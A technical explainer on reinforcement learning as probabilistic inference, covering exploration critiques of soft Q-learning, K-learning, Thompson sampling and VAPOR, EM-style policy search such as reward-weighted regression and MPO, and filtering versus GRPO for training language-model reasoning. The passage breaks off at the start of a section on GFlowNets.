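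Levine makes the strong claim that decision making is "simply an inference problem in a particular type of graphical model". Rawat makes only the weak claim that the framework is a mathematical language that reveals connections between algorithms. In Rawat's account, the framework's "inference" is a way of computing, not a way of learning from data.

### Planning in a known world, learning in an unknown one

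A planner that knows the rewards and transition probabilities only has to calculate, but a learner has to estimate them from data that its own actions determine. For example, a courier who never drives through a new tunnel won't learn how long it takes. The learner therefore has to weigh an action's immediate reward against the information it would provide, which researchers call the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

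Only some uncertainty is worth exploring. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) gives the example of a biased coin. More flips improve the estimate of how often it lands on heads, but the next flip stays as random as before. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and exploring reduces it.

The usual measure of how well an agent learns is its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. The figures below are averages over the agent's prior beliefs about the world.

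### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) tests the strong claim on a very small problem. In each episode, the agent picks one of N actions. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The other actions, the fillers, always earn 0.999.

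If there are more than three episodes, the best strategy is to try action 2 immediately. If it earns 2, the agent keeps choosing it and has no regret. If it earns −2, the agent has earned 3 less than it would have with action 1, and switches. The average total regret is 1.5. Never trying action 2 would add an average regret of 0.5 per episode.

Soft Q-learning, which was derived from the optimality variables, does much worse. It weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward divided by the temperature, and the expected reward of action 2 is 0. With ten actions and a temperature of 1, it chooses action 2 with probability 0.04 and needs about 25 episodes to try it. At a temperature of 0.2, it needs about 1,300. A very high temperature is best, because the agent then chooses almost uniformly at random and needs only about ten episodes. Even if that agent acts greedily once it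 has seen the reward of action 2, its regret is 6 with ten actions and 51 with a hundred.

O'Donoghue and colleagues report that regret grows linearly with the number of actions at the best temperature and would typically grow exponentially at others. In this problem, the exponential growth comes from lowering the temperature, and at any fixed temperature the wait is still roughly proportional to the number of actions.

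### The critique, premise by premise

The argument against the strong claim has four steps:

1. A learning agent must choose some actions for what they will teach it.
2. To do this efficiently, it needs a measure of its epistemic uncertainty.
3. The optimality variables depend only on expected reward, so an action that always earns 0 gets the same weight as one that earns either 2 or −2.
4. Their posterior is therefore not the probability that an action is optimal given the data, and an agent that acts on it can explore very badly.

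The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third depends partly on presentation. Levine writes the reward as a given function, while O'Donoghue and colleagues replace it with the average reward under the agent's current beliefs. They acknowledge that this differs slightly from Levine's version, but show in an appendix that it leads to essentially the same algorithms.

The bandit illustrates the fourth step. Given what the agent knows, actions 1 and 2 each have a probability of 0.5 of being optimal, and each filler has a probability of 0. But at temperature 1 with ten actions, soft Q-learning chooses a filler with probability 0.85.

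### Why nobody computes the exact answer

A Bayes-optimal agent considers every action it might take, everything it might then observe, and how each observation would change its beliefs and later choices. With two actions and two possible observations per step, looking 20 steps ahead involves about a trillion branches. Some special cases, such as independent actions in one-step episodes, have efficient solutions. Otherwise the exact calculation is intractable for all but the smallest problems, and direct approximations can fail badly with too little computation.

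O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the original reinforcement learning problem was always an inference problem, provided that the inference covers the agent's future actions and observations. This stretches the meaning of "inference", because the agent must also use its beliefs to choose actions that maximise expected reward. For example, it should choose action 1 with one episode left and action 2 with a hundred left, although the probability that action 2 is optimal is 0.5 in both cases. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) better describes reinforcement learning as "a statistical inference problem wrapped in a control problem".

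Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is an approximation that needs much less computation. Before each episode, the agent draws one possible world from its posterior, finds the best policy for that world and follows it for the whole episode. In the bandit, it tries action 2 with probability 0.5 in each episode until it knows the reward. If action 2 is good, the agent waits one episode on average before trying it, which gives an average regret of 1. If action 2 is bad, trying it gives a regret of 3. The average over both cases is 2, however many fillers there are, because a filler is not the best action in any world the agent might draw.

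Thompson sampling does not account for how much time is left. With one episode left, it would still try action 2 half of the time and earn 0.5 on average, even though action 1 would earn 1. In large problems, keeping a posterior over whole worlds and solving a new one for each episode also takes a lot of computation.

### K-learning

K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, keeps the exponential but applies it before averaging over what the agent doesn't know. For the bandit, this is a short probabilistic program:

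```
var chooseAction = function() {
  var action = uniformDraw(actions)
  var world = uniformDraw(['action 2 is good', 'action 2 is bad'])
  factor(reward(action, world) / temperature)
  return action
}
```

At temperature 1, the weight of action 2 is now 0.5 · exp(2) + 0.5 · exp(−2), or 3.76, compared with 2.72 for action 1. Lowering the temperature makes the agent more likely to try action 2, but makes soft Q-learning less likely to try it.

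This is the same average of exponentials that made the courier park where the tow truck comes. That was a mistake because the truck comes by chance, so the courier faces the same risk every time. In this case, the agent learns the value of `world` after one try and can stop if it is unfavorable. The program is only safe if `world` stands for something the agent can learn.

O'Donoghue derives the method from a utility function that makes the agent seek epistemic risk. Apart from plain expected reward, the exponential is the only utility function for which the value of a sum of independent payoffs equals the sum of their values. This lets the agent calculate values one step at a time.

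In larger problems, the exact average is hard to compute, so K-learning uses an upper bound:

K(s, a) = expected reward + σ² / (2α · n(s, a)) + average of V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp( K(s, a) / α )

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, σ is a constant and α is the temperature. The policy is proportional to exp(K/α). The two changes from soft Q-learning are a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience and a schedule for the temperature.

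The table shows the choices in the first episode with ten actions, and the average regret. The soft Q-learning agent acts greedily once it has tried action 2.

| Method | Action 1 | Action 2 | Eight fillers | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| K-learning, temperature 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning, very high temperature | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 6 |
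| Soft Q-learning, temperature 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 13.7 |

O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove a bound that links K-learning to Thompson sampling. At every state,

V(s) ≥ expected optimal value + α · (KL divergence of the true probabilities of optimality from the K-learning policy)

On average, Thompson sampling chooses each action with its true probability of being optimal, so the bound limits how far K-learning can be from Thompson sampling. In the bandit at temperature 0.2, the left side is 1.88 and the right side is 1.5 + 0.2 · 1.57, or 1.81. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters because if K-learning gave zero probability to an action that might be optimal, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would fail. Variational inference usually reverses the order, so it could rule out such an action without penalty.

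K-learning's regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than the square root of the number of time steps, up to logarithmic factors, so its average regret per step tends to zero. Thompson sampling has a matching guarantee under the same assumptions.

### DeepSea

In the bandit, the agent can learn what it needs to know from one try, but in DeepSea it must make a long series of correct choices before it learns anything. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move to the right incurs a small penalty. The only reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only if it goes right every time. An agent that chooses at random in a grid with 20 rows needs about a million episodes to find the reward.

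O'Donoghue and colleagues ran soft Q-learning, K-learning and Thompson sampling on grids of increasing size. Learning time grew gradually for K-learning and Thompson sampling, but soft Q-learning failed on large grids. The pattern was the same when they replaced the tables of values with small neural networks and used groups of networks to approximate the posterior.

On bsuite, a collection of small tasks that test different abilities, the neural versions of K-learning and Thompson sampling had similar scores overall, while soft Q-learning was markedly worse on exploration. Soft Q-learning also did worse on some basic tasks, but the researchers attribute this to a temperature tuned for DeepSea, which caused too many random actions elsewhere. Its scores on those basic tasks are therefore weak evidence against the framework. DeepSea is deliberately hard for undirected exploration, so it demonstrates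 the failure but doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

### The probability of lying on the optimal path

Tarbouriech and colleagues show that replacing the artificial posterior with the true probability that each action is optimal can also fail. In their example, the last state in a chain has a reward of 1 or −1, with equal probability. At each earlier state, the agent can leave with zero reward or receive a tiny negative reward for moving right.

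Moving right is optimal at every state if the last state is good; otherwise, leaving is optimal. The probability that moving right is optimal is therefore 0.5 at every state. An agent that draws a new action from these probabilities at each state usually leaves early. With 20 decisions to make, it reaches the end about once in a million episodes, no more often than soft Q-learning does.

The mistake is that the choices are inconsistent, since no possible world makes it optimal to move right five times and then leave. The team instead calculates the probability that the optimal policy visits each state-action pair. Moving right from the first state still has a probability of 0.5. But an agent that has already moved right can only be on the optimal path if the last state is good, so it keeps moving right.

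| Method | Expected episodes to reach the last state |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1 |
| Soft Q-learning | Exponential in the length of the chain |
| Probability that each action is optimal | Exponential in the length of the chain |
| Probability of lying on the optimal path | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| VAPOR | 1 |

Thompson sampling succeeds because it follows one sampled policy for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average visits to each pair equal the probability that the pair lies on the optimal path. Computing this probability directly is usually intractable, so they developed VAPOR, which approximates it by choosing visit probabilities λ that maximise

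Σ λ(s, a) · [ expected reward + σ(s, a) · √( −2 log λ(s, a) ) ]

The sum runs over all states, actions and time steps, and λ must be achievable by some policy. The term σ(s, a) measures uncertainty about the average reward of the pair (s, a), so a pair gets a bonus only if there is more to learn about its reward. In the ten-action bandit, the solution is 0.56 for action 1, 0.44 for action 2 and 0 for the fillers, which is close to the true probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

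VAPOR effectively gives each state-action pair its own temperature. Apart from some small extra terms, K-learning is the special case in which all pairs share one temperature. VAPOR's regret guarantee matches the best known guarantees for K-learning and Thompson sampling, but the proof assumes bounded average rewards and independent priors of a standard form.

The optimisation problem grows with the number of states, actions and time steps, so the team made VAPOR-lite, a looser version for neural networks. It measures uncertainty by how much ten reward predictors disagree, and rewards randomness only where they disagree. VAPOR-lite solved DeepSea grids with 100 rows within 40,000 episodes, while soft Q-learning solves grids with about 14 rows in 100,000 episodes.

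On 57 Atari games, an agent with VAPOR-lite needed about half as many frames to match the best median score of the same agent without it. It needed about two thirds as many to match the agent with an ordinary entropy bonus. VAPOR-lite helped most in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Part of the gain could have come from its separate reward bonus for uncertainty, so the team gave that bonus to every agent in a further test. Adjusting the entropy bonus for each state and action still worked best. These agents were simpler than the strongest Atari agents of the time, so it is unclear how much VAPOR-lite would improve those.

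### What the framework can still claim

Levine's derivation of the posterior is sound for a given reward and model, and Todorov and Kappen did not set out to solve exploration. But Levine's tutorial also calls the dynamics "in general unknown" and lists a natural exploration strategy among the framework's benefits, so the critique addresses a claim Levine made.

The inference reading has been useful in practice. Murphy says its main advantage is learning from another policy's data without corrections that can make the estimates very noisy. Levine describes a four-legged robot whose reward depends only on its speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes it run in one arbitrary direction, but the maximum-entropy policy makes it run in any direction with equal probability, which is a good starting point for training it to run in a specific one. Rawat finds the benefits clearest in robotics and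 continuous control, where the approach makes policies more robust and optimisation smoother.

The critics accept much of this. O'Donoghue and colleagues write that the algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and are often easy to implement with neural networks. They also accept interpreting particular algorithms as inference, as long as nobody mistakes the dummy probabilities for the chance that an action is optimal. Murphy has come to a similar position, and notes that the inference approach in his overview does not address epistemic uncertainty.

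The weak claim therefore still holds, but the strong claim fails for Levine's optimality variables. The methods that repair it require a posterior over the unknown world, which the original framework omits.

### Later work

Several later methods add the missing uncertainty. *EUBRL* (2025) pairs the optimality variable with a binary "uncertainty" variable. When the agent knows little about an action, the objective gives more weight to exploring it and less to its estimated reward, which is still unreliable. As evidence accumulates, the weight shifts back to the reward.

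*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) instead works out a posterior over the optimal values. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) uses such a posterior to compute the probability that a whole policy is optimal, which is the kind of inference about optimality the critics asked for.

Piray comes closest to a reply in defence of the original approach. His bandit with drifting values is notoriously hard to solve exactly because the best choice depends on all the options together. By conditioning on future optimality, he can score each option separately and choose by comparing the scores. Exploration comes from the posterior, with no added bonus. But unlike Levine's model, his includes the agent's beliefs about each option's current value and sets the probability of optimality with the sigmoid instead of the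 exponential.

An agent can also seek information and then fail to use it. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) tests agents that can visit a cue before choosing a goal. One version visited the cue in every episode but reached the best outcome in only 1 percent of them. Its simplified posterior could not make later actions depend on what the cue revealed. A planner that assigned value to information but evaluated only fixed sequences of actions succeeded in 12 percent. Sophisticated Inference, a tree-search method that plans a response to each possible observation, succeeded in 95 percent, and the paper's full method did about as well without tree search.

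For language models, the defence that exploration is not the bottleneck has weakened. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls exploration a central challenge in training models to reason, because the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. If each step is right with probability 0.9, a 50-step solution is right about once in 200 attempts. *LAD* (2026) cites a growing body of research that attributes the limits of this kind of training to insufficient exploration.

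Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *TRE* that the standard entropy bonus has negligible effects on language models or makes them worse. They attribute this to the huge number of unsuitable tokens available at every step. If the bonus moves 0.1 percent of the probability to such tokens at each step, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. Their method, which encourages randomness only among plausible tokens, outperformed the standard bonus on mathematics, number puzzles and matching human preferences.

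## How does policy search work as expectation-maximization?

In policy search, expectation-maximization (EM) repeatedly conditions a policy on success and uses the posterior as the new policy. Toussaint and Storkey's EM planner needed a model of the world. Later EM methods learn from recorded experience instead, first on robots and more recently on language models.

### A lower bound that cannot fall

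The aim is to increase log p(O = 1), the log probability that a policy π succeeds. This is the logarithm of a sum over every possible trajectory, which is hard to maximise directly. EM therefore introduces a second distribution over trajectories, q, and works with a lower bound that holds for any q:

log p(O = 1) ≥ average under q of log p(O = 1 | trajectory) − KL( q ‖ trajectories of π )

The difference between the two sides is the KL divergence of q from the posterior, meaning the policy's own trajectories conditioned on success. Each round has two steps:

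1. The E-step keeps the policy fixed and chooses the q that maximises the bound. The best choice is the posterior, which makes the two sides equal. In practice, the algorithm reweights recorded experience by how likely it makes success.
2. The M-step keeps q fixed and chooses the policy that maximises the bound. The policy only affects the average log probability of the actions in q, so this is ordinary supervised learning on the reweighted data.

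Neither step can lower the bound, and the E-step makes the bound equal to the log probability of success. The log probability therefore cannot fall from one round to the next. The table follows the courier who starts by tossing a coin to choose between the stairs, which succeed with probability 0.9, and the lift, which succeeds with probability 0.5.

| Stage | Policy's probability of the stairs | Bound | Log probability of success |
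|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with q equal to the policy | 0.500 | −0.399 | −0.357 |
| After the E-step | 0.500 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| After the M-step | 0.643 | −0.315 | −0.278 |
| After the second E-step | 0.643 | −0.278 | −0.278 |

This guarantee covers only the event that defines success, as with a single round of conditioning, and repeating the rounds can make the harm worse. In the parking problem at temperature 1, each round multiplies the odds of parking on the street by 1.36, so the average reward falls towards −5 while the bound keeps rising.

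Murphy describes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as an E-step without an M-step. Its prior over actions never changes, so the policy stays random. In EM, each new policy becomes the prior for the next round, so the randomness gradually disappears.

### Reward-weighted regression

In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) turned EM into a learning method for robots. The robot tries actions and receives a reward for each. The E-step weights each action by its exponentiated reward, and the M-step fits the policy to the weighted actions by regression.

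Suppose the policy draws actions from a bell curve and the robot has tried actions 0, 1 and 2, with rewards −2, −1 and 0. At temperature 1, the weights are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. The new mean is the weighted average of the actions:

(0 · 0.135 + 1 · 0.368 + 2 · 1) / (0.135 + 0.368 + 1) = 1.58

The unweighted mean was 1. The variance also falls, from 0.67 to 0.42, so the next actions will vary less. If the mean depends on the state, the same calculation becomes a weighted least-squares fit.

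A weighted average of actions always lies between the smallest and largest actions tried. The policy can therefore reach a distant target only if its random variation keeps producing actions closer to that target. Suppose the best action is 5, the reward is −(a − 5)²/2, and the policy starts with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited samples at temperature 1, the mean after n rounds is 5n/(n + 1) and the variance is 1/(n + 1). The mean reaches 4.55 after ten rounds and 4.95 after a hundred. With few samples, the variance can collapse before the mean gets close to 5.

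Peters and Schaal also adjust the temperature in each round with a second M-step. They treat the reward as a positive cost and set the new temperature to its weighted average. In the example, the temperature falls from 1 to 0.42, which makes the next round more selective. On a simple one-dimensional problem, adjusting the temperature made learning four times as fast.

The main task was to move a robot's hand along a path without a model of the arm's masses and forces. A simulated arm with three joints learned this in about two hours of real-time training, and its motor commands were almost identical to the optimal ones. An arm with seven joints took about six hours and followed the path almost as well, but its commands were further from optimal.

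The EM argument shows that exact updates never make success less likely, but it doesn't show that they find the best policy. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proves that they converge to the best policy if every reward is positive and the initial policy gives every action nonzero probability. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that repeatedly imitating successful trajectories amounts to the same update, and gives explicit bounds on the number of rounds needed. Both proofs cover weights proportional to the expected return, not to the average of the exponentiated return.

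### Limiting the distance from the data

A low temperature makes an update concentrate on the few best results so far, which may have been lucky. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, limit how far each update can go instead of choosing a temperature. The new distribution over states and actions must have a KL divergence of at most ε from the recorded data. The policy with the highest expected reward under this limit has the familiar exponential form:

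π(a | s) ∝ q(s, a) · exp( δ(s, a) / η )

Here q(s, a) is how often the pair occurs in the data, and η is the temperature. The term δ(s, a) is the reward plus the average value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It measures how much better the action is than the value function predicts.

The algorithm finds the temperature and the value function together by solving a dual problem, a second optimisation whose solution gives the strength of each constraint in the first. With a single state, the dual problem is to minimise

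η · ε + η · log [ average over the data of exp( reward / η ) ]

The minimum is at the temperature where the KL divergence reaches its limit. For the three actions above, a limit of 0.1 nats gives a temperature of 1.76 and a new mean of 1.36. A limit of about 0.27 nats gives a temperature of 1 and the earlier mean of 1.58. Multiplying every reward by 60 also multiplies the temperature by 60 and leaves the policy unchanged, so it no longer matters whether the designer counts minutes or seconds.

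Because δ averages over next states before the exponential, the method does not rely on lucky outcomes if its averages are accurate. But without a model of the world, it averages the recorded outcomes of each state-action pair. If the robot tried an action only once in a state, that average is a single outcome, which may have been lucky.

On three small test problems, relative entropy policy search did better than two policy-gradient methods, which change the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the expected reward. It also learned faster than SARSA, a standard method, on a task where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. In a harder test, simulated table tennis, it learned to choose among many prepared strokes. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24 percent of the time, it could converge prematurely at about 39 percent, even though it limits the size of each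 update. From a better starting policy, it reached up to 59 percent.

### MPO

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, combined these ideas with neural networks. Their method, MPO, repeats three steps:

1. A network learns Q(s, a), the expected return of each action under the current policy, from stored experience. Some of that experience can come from older policies.
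2. In the E-step, the algorithm draws several actions from the current policy at each stored state and weights them by exp(Q/η). A dual problem sets η so that the reweighted distribution stays within a KL limit of the policy.
3. In the M-step, the policy network learns to imitate the weighted actions, with a second KL limit on how far it can move from the old policy.

Q already averages over chance outcomes, so in the parking problem an accurate Q gives the street a lower weight than the garage. The network can also score actions the robot never tried in a given state, which reduces the need for new experience.

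For bell-curve policies, the team set separate limits in the M-step on changes to the mean (0.1) and the covariance, or spread (0.0001), so that the policy could move quickly without losing its variety. They proved that a variant of the algorithm never lowers its objective if its steps are small enough, though it may stop at a local maximum. The proof assumes exact values, which a neural network does not provide.

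The team tested MPO on 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling a humanoid, with the same KL limits throughout. On average, it needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories to reach its best performance. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, took about ten times as long on several tasks. In a parkour course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories to match what PPO achieved with about a million. When the team replaced the automatic KL limit with a fixed entropy bonus, the bonus needed tuning for each task.

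MPO had weaker results on five Atari games, which the team included only as a proof of concept. It tied for the best score on Pong but scored 10,317 on Q*bert, compared with 23,784 for C51, a leading method at the time.

A follow-up, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), found that the tightest limit it tried on the mean, 0.001, worked best for teaching a humanoid to stand. On a parkour task, a loose limit hurt performance and a very tight one slowed learning. *V-MPO* (2019) adapted the method to learn from the current policy's own experience. It conditions on the event that the new policy improves on the old one.

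### Which way the KL divergence runs

We can fit a policy π to a target distribution q by minimising the KL divergence in either direction. The forward direction, KL(q ‖ π), penalises the policy for missing anything that q includes, while the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ q), penalises it for doing anything that q makes improbable.

The difference is clearest when the policy is too simple to match the target. Suppose a drone can avoid a tree by steering to −1 or +1, and q gives each option half the probability. A bell curve fitted in the forward direction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It covers both options, but 38 percent of its actions are within half a unit of straight ahead, where the tree is. A bell curve fitted in the reverse direction covers only one option. A policy that can represent both options exactly can match q in either direction.

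| Method | Weight on an action | How it sets the temperature | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | exp(reward/temperature) | Extra M-step | None; forward fit |
| Relative entropy policy search | exp(δ/temperature) | Dual problem | New distribution from the data (reverse) |
| MPO | exp(Q/temperature) | Dual problem | Reverse in the E-step, old policy from new policy (forward) in the M-step |

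Reward-weighted regression can average two good actions into a bad one, as in the drone example. Peters and Schaal avoid this by learning a separate controller for each small range of arm positions. Within such a range, averaging several commands that produce the right movement gives a command that also produces it.

Relative entropy policy search has the opposite weakness. Its divergence is infinite if the new policy takes an action that never occurs in the data, but finite if it drops one that does. The policy therefore stays close to the data but can lose useful variety, which may be what happened in table tennis. MPO measures divergence in the same direction in its E-step, but its M-step reverses the direction, so the divergence becomes infinite if the new policy drops an old action completely. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say this makes the policy less likely to lose its randomness too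 early.

### Language models trained on their own correct answers

A language model can also learn from its own correct solutions. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, has a model write step-by-step solutions to problems with known answers, keeps those that end in the right answer, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. For problems the model gets wrong, STaR includes the answer in the prompt and has the model generate reasoning that leads to it.

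Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, show that this filtering is an E-step. They set the probability of O = 1 to be proportional to the reward, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The posterior is then

q(solution | problem) ∝ reward · p(solution | problem)

To sample from the posterior over solutions given correctness, the software draws solutions from the model and discards the wrong ones, as rejection sampling does for `condition(correct)`. If 8 of 32 solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1/8. The M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on those eight.

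Filtering also works with graded rewards. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes accepting each sample with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is an upper limit on the reward and α is the temperature. With rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and α = 1, the acceptance probabilities are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, the same as the weights in reward-weighted regression. At low temperatures this method rejects almost every sample, so developers often keep a fixed fraction of the best samples instead. The samples they keep still come from a posterior of the same form, but for a reshaped reward.

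Singh and colleagues tested their version, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. For each problem, they drew 32 solutions in competition mathematics or 64 in programming, and kept at most ten correct ones. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for a larger one. On programming, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Fine-tuning the models on their own solutions also improved them more than fine-tuning on human-written ones, even with only one solution per problem from each source.

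Running more rounds helped in mathematics. The larger model reached 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three, compared with 40.3 percent after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. In programming, the second round made the results worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the programming set had only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as the mathematics set.

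The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that STaR's gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several successors, including B-STaR, which balances exploration and exploitation, and rStar-Math, which achieved strong results with small models. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes filtering for correct answers as common practice in recent supervised fine-tuning.

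### Where filtering stalls

If none of the samples for a problem is correct, the E-step has nothing to keep. STaR could not get started with GPT-2, an early language model, even on arithmetic. Showing the model the answer avoids this problem, but Singh and colleagues found that doing so produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Yes-or-no questions also lead to such solutions, because a model is often right by chance.

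Filtering also gives easy problems more weight. With 32 samples per problem, a problem that the model solves three times in four contributes 24 solutions, while one that it solves only once contributes one. Exact EM on the log probability of success would give both problems the same total weight. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive this weighting by accuracy in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, and find it in reinforcement learning with 0/1 rewards too. ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem reduces the imbalance in this example from 24:1 to 10:1.

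Discarding wrong answers loses information. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) finds problems on which a model fails often and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding that a filtered dataset would not show. V-STaR uses both correct and incorrect solutions to train a verifier that picks the best answer, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports accuracy gains of 4 to 17 percent. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

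### Filtering and policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods can learn from wrong answers as well as correct ones. GRPO, one of the most common for language models, samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

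With a 0/1 reward, the first step of fine-tuning on correct answers in each round has the same average direction as a policy-gradient step. Subtracting a baseline to penalise wrong answers doesn't change that average direction, because making correct answers more probable already makes the others less probable. The two approaches differ because of random variation in small samples, taking several steps on the same data, and GRPO's rescaling of each question.

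*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT is repeated filtering, and RAFT++ also corrects for changes in the model during a round and limits their size. Reinforce is a basic policy gradient. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
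| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy had dropped quickly, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help maintain exploration. But not all wrong answers were useful. In their tests, basic Reinforce improved most when they dropped questions whose answers were all wrong. GRPO does this automatically because every answer to such a question has the same reward.

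### Does filtering reduce diversity?

Exact conditioning preserves the relative frequencies of the correct solutions, but small samples do not. Suppose 1 percent of a model's correct solutions to a problem use an unusual method. If the E-step keeps eight correct solutions, it misses that method 92 percent of the time. Training on those eight solutions then tends to make the method rarer, and after several rounds it may disappear.

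Policy gradients can lose variety for another reason. Without a KL penalty, every distribution over correct answers has the same expected reward, so the objective does not favor variety. With a KL penalty that shrinks towards zero, the target becomes the same posterior as in filtering, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains. But training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, so it avoids wrong answers and may drop some correct ones.

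A common test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. ReST-EM improved pass@k for every k that Singh and colleagues tried, with the largest gain for a single attempt. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that models trained with Reinforce and GRPO became more accurate on single attempts but scored below the original model at high k on two mathematics benchmarks. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also reduces variety on questions the model has not yet solved.

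*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and filtering on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and got the opposite result to Xiong and colleagues. On school mathematics, GRPO reduced entropy and the number of different answers per problem, while filtering increased both. Most of the difference in the number of answers came from GRPO making fewer mistakes, but the wording of its correct solutions was also about 15 percent less varied. On a single attempt, the GRPO model solved 63.4 percent of problems, and the filtered model solved 57.1 percent, slightly less than before training. With 32 attempts, both solved about 97 percent.

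The filter in this experiment kept only the shortest correct answer out of eight, so it conditioned on a narrower event than correctness. Training was also short, at 187 steps. These choices may explain part of the disagreement with Xiong and colleagues, whose filter kept every correct answer. On harder problems, neither approach significantly improved on the starting model. With up to four attempts, the filtered model was 3 to 3.5 percentage points worse, and GRPO showed no significant difference.

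## What changes when plans are sampled in proportion to reward?

Some tasks call for many good answers instead of one. A laboratory that can test 200 candidate drugs at a time learns little from 200 near-copies of the same molecule, especially if the score that ranked them is only a rough prediction. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for such tasks. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and is trained to make the probability of finishing with object x proportional to its reward R(x), which must be positive.

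Suppose there are three possible objects, with rewards 1, 2 and 5. The rewards add up to 8, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces the objects with probabilities 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, while a maximiser always produces the third. A computer could list all three objects and draw one, but the molecule task that Bengio and colleagues studied has up to 10¹⁶ states, far too many to list.

### Flow through a network

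Suppose a source pours 8 litres of water a minute into a network of pipes. Each junction represents a partly built object, each pipe adds one part, and each outlet represents a finished object and drains as many litres a minute as that object's reward. No water leaks, so a drop that follows the current reaches each outlet with probability proportional to the reward.

Let F(s → s′) be the flow along the step from s to s′. The flow-matching condition requires, at every unfinished object s′ after the start,

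Σ_s F(s → s′) = Σ_s″ F(s′ → s″)

The flow into a finished object x must equal its reward, R(x). The policy takes each step with a probability equal to that step's share of the flow out of the current state.

A neural network estimates the flows. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of inflow and outflow at the states on the training trajectories. These trajectories can come from any policy that gives every possible trajectory a nonzero probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the estimated inflow equals the outflow at every state, the network samples exactly in proportion to reward.

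### Two routes to the same object

Let the three objects be molecules made of two blocks: PP with reward 1, PQ with reward 2 and QQ with reward 5. The builder adds one block at a time, so it can make PQ in two orders but the others in only one. The obvious program gets the proportions wrong:

```
var reward = {PP: 1, PQ: 2, QQ: 5}

var build = function() {
  var first = uniformDraw(['P', 'Q'])
  var second = uniformDraw(['P', 'Q'])
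  var molecule = (first == second) ? first + second : 'PQ'
  factor(Math.log(reward[molecule]))
  return molecule
}
```

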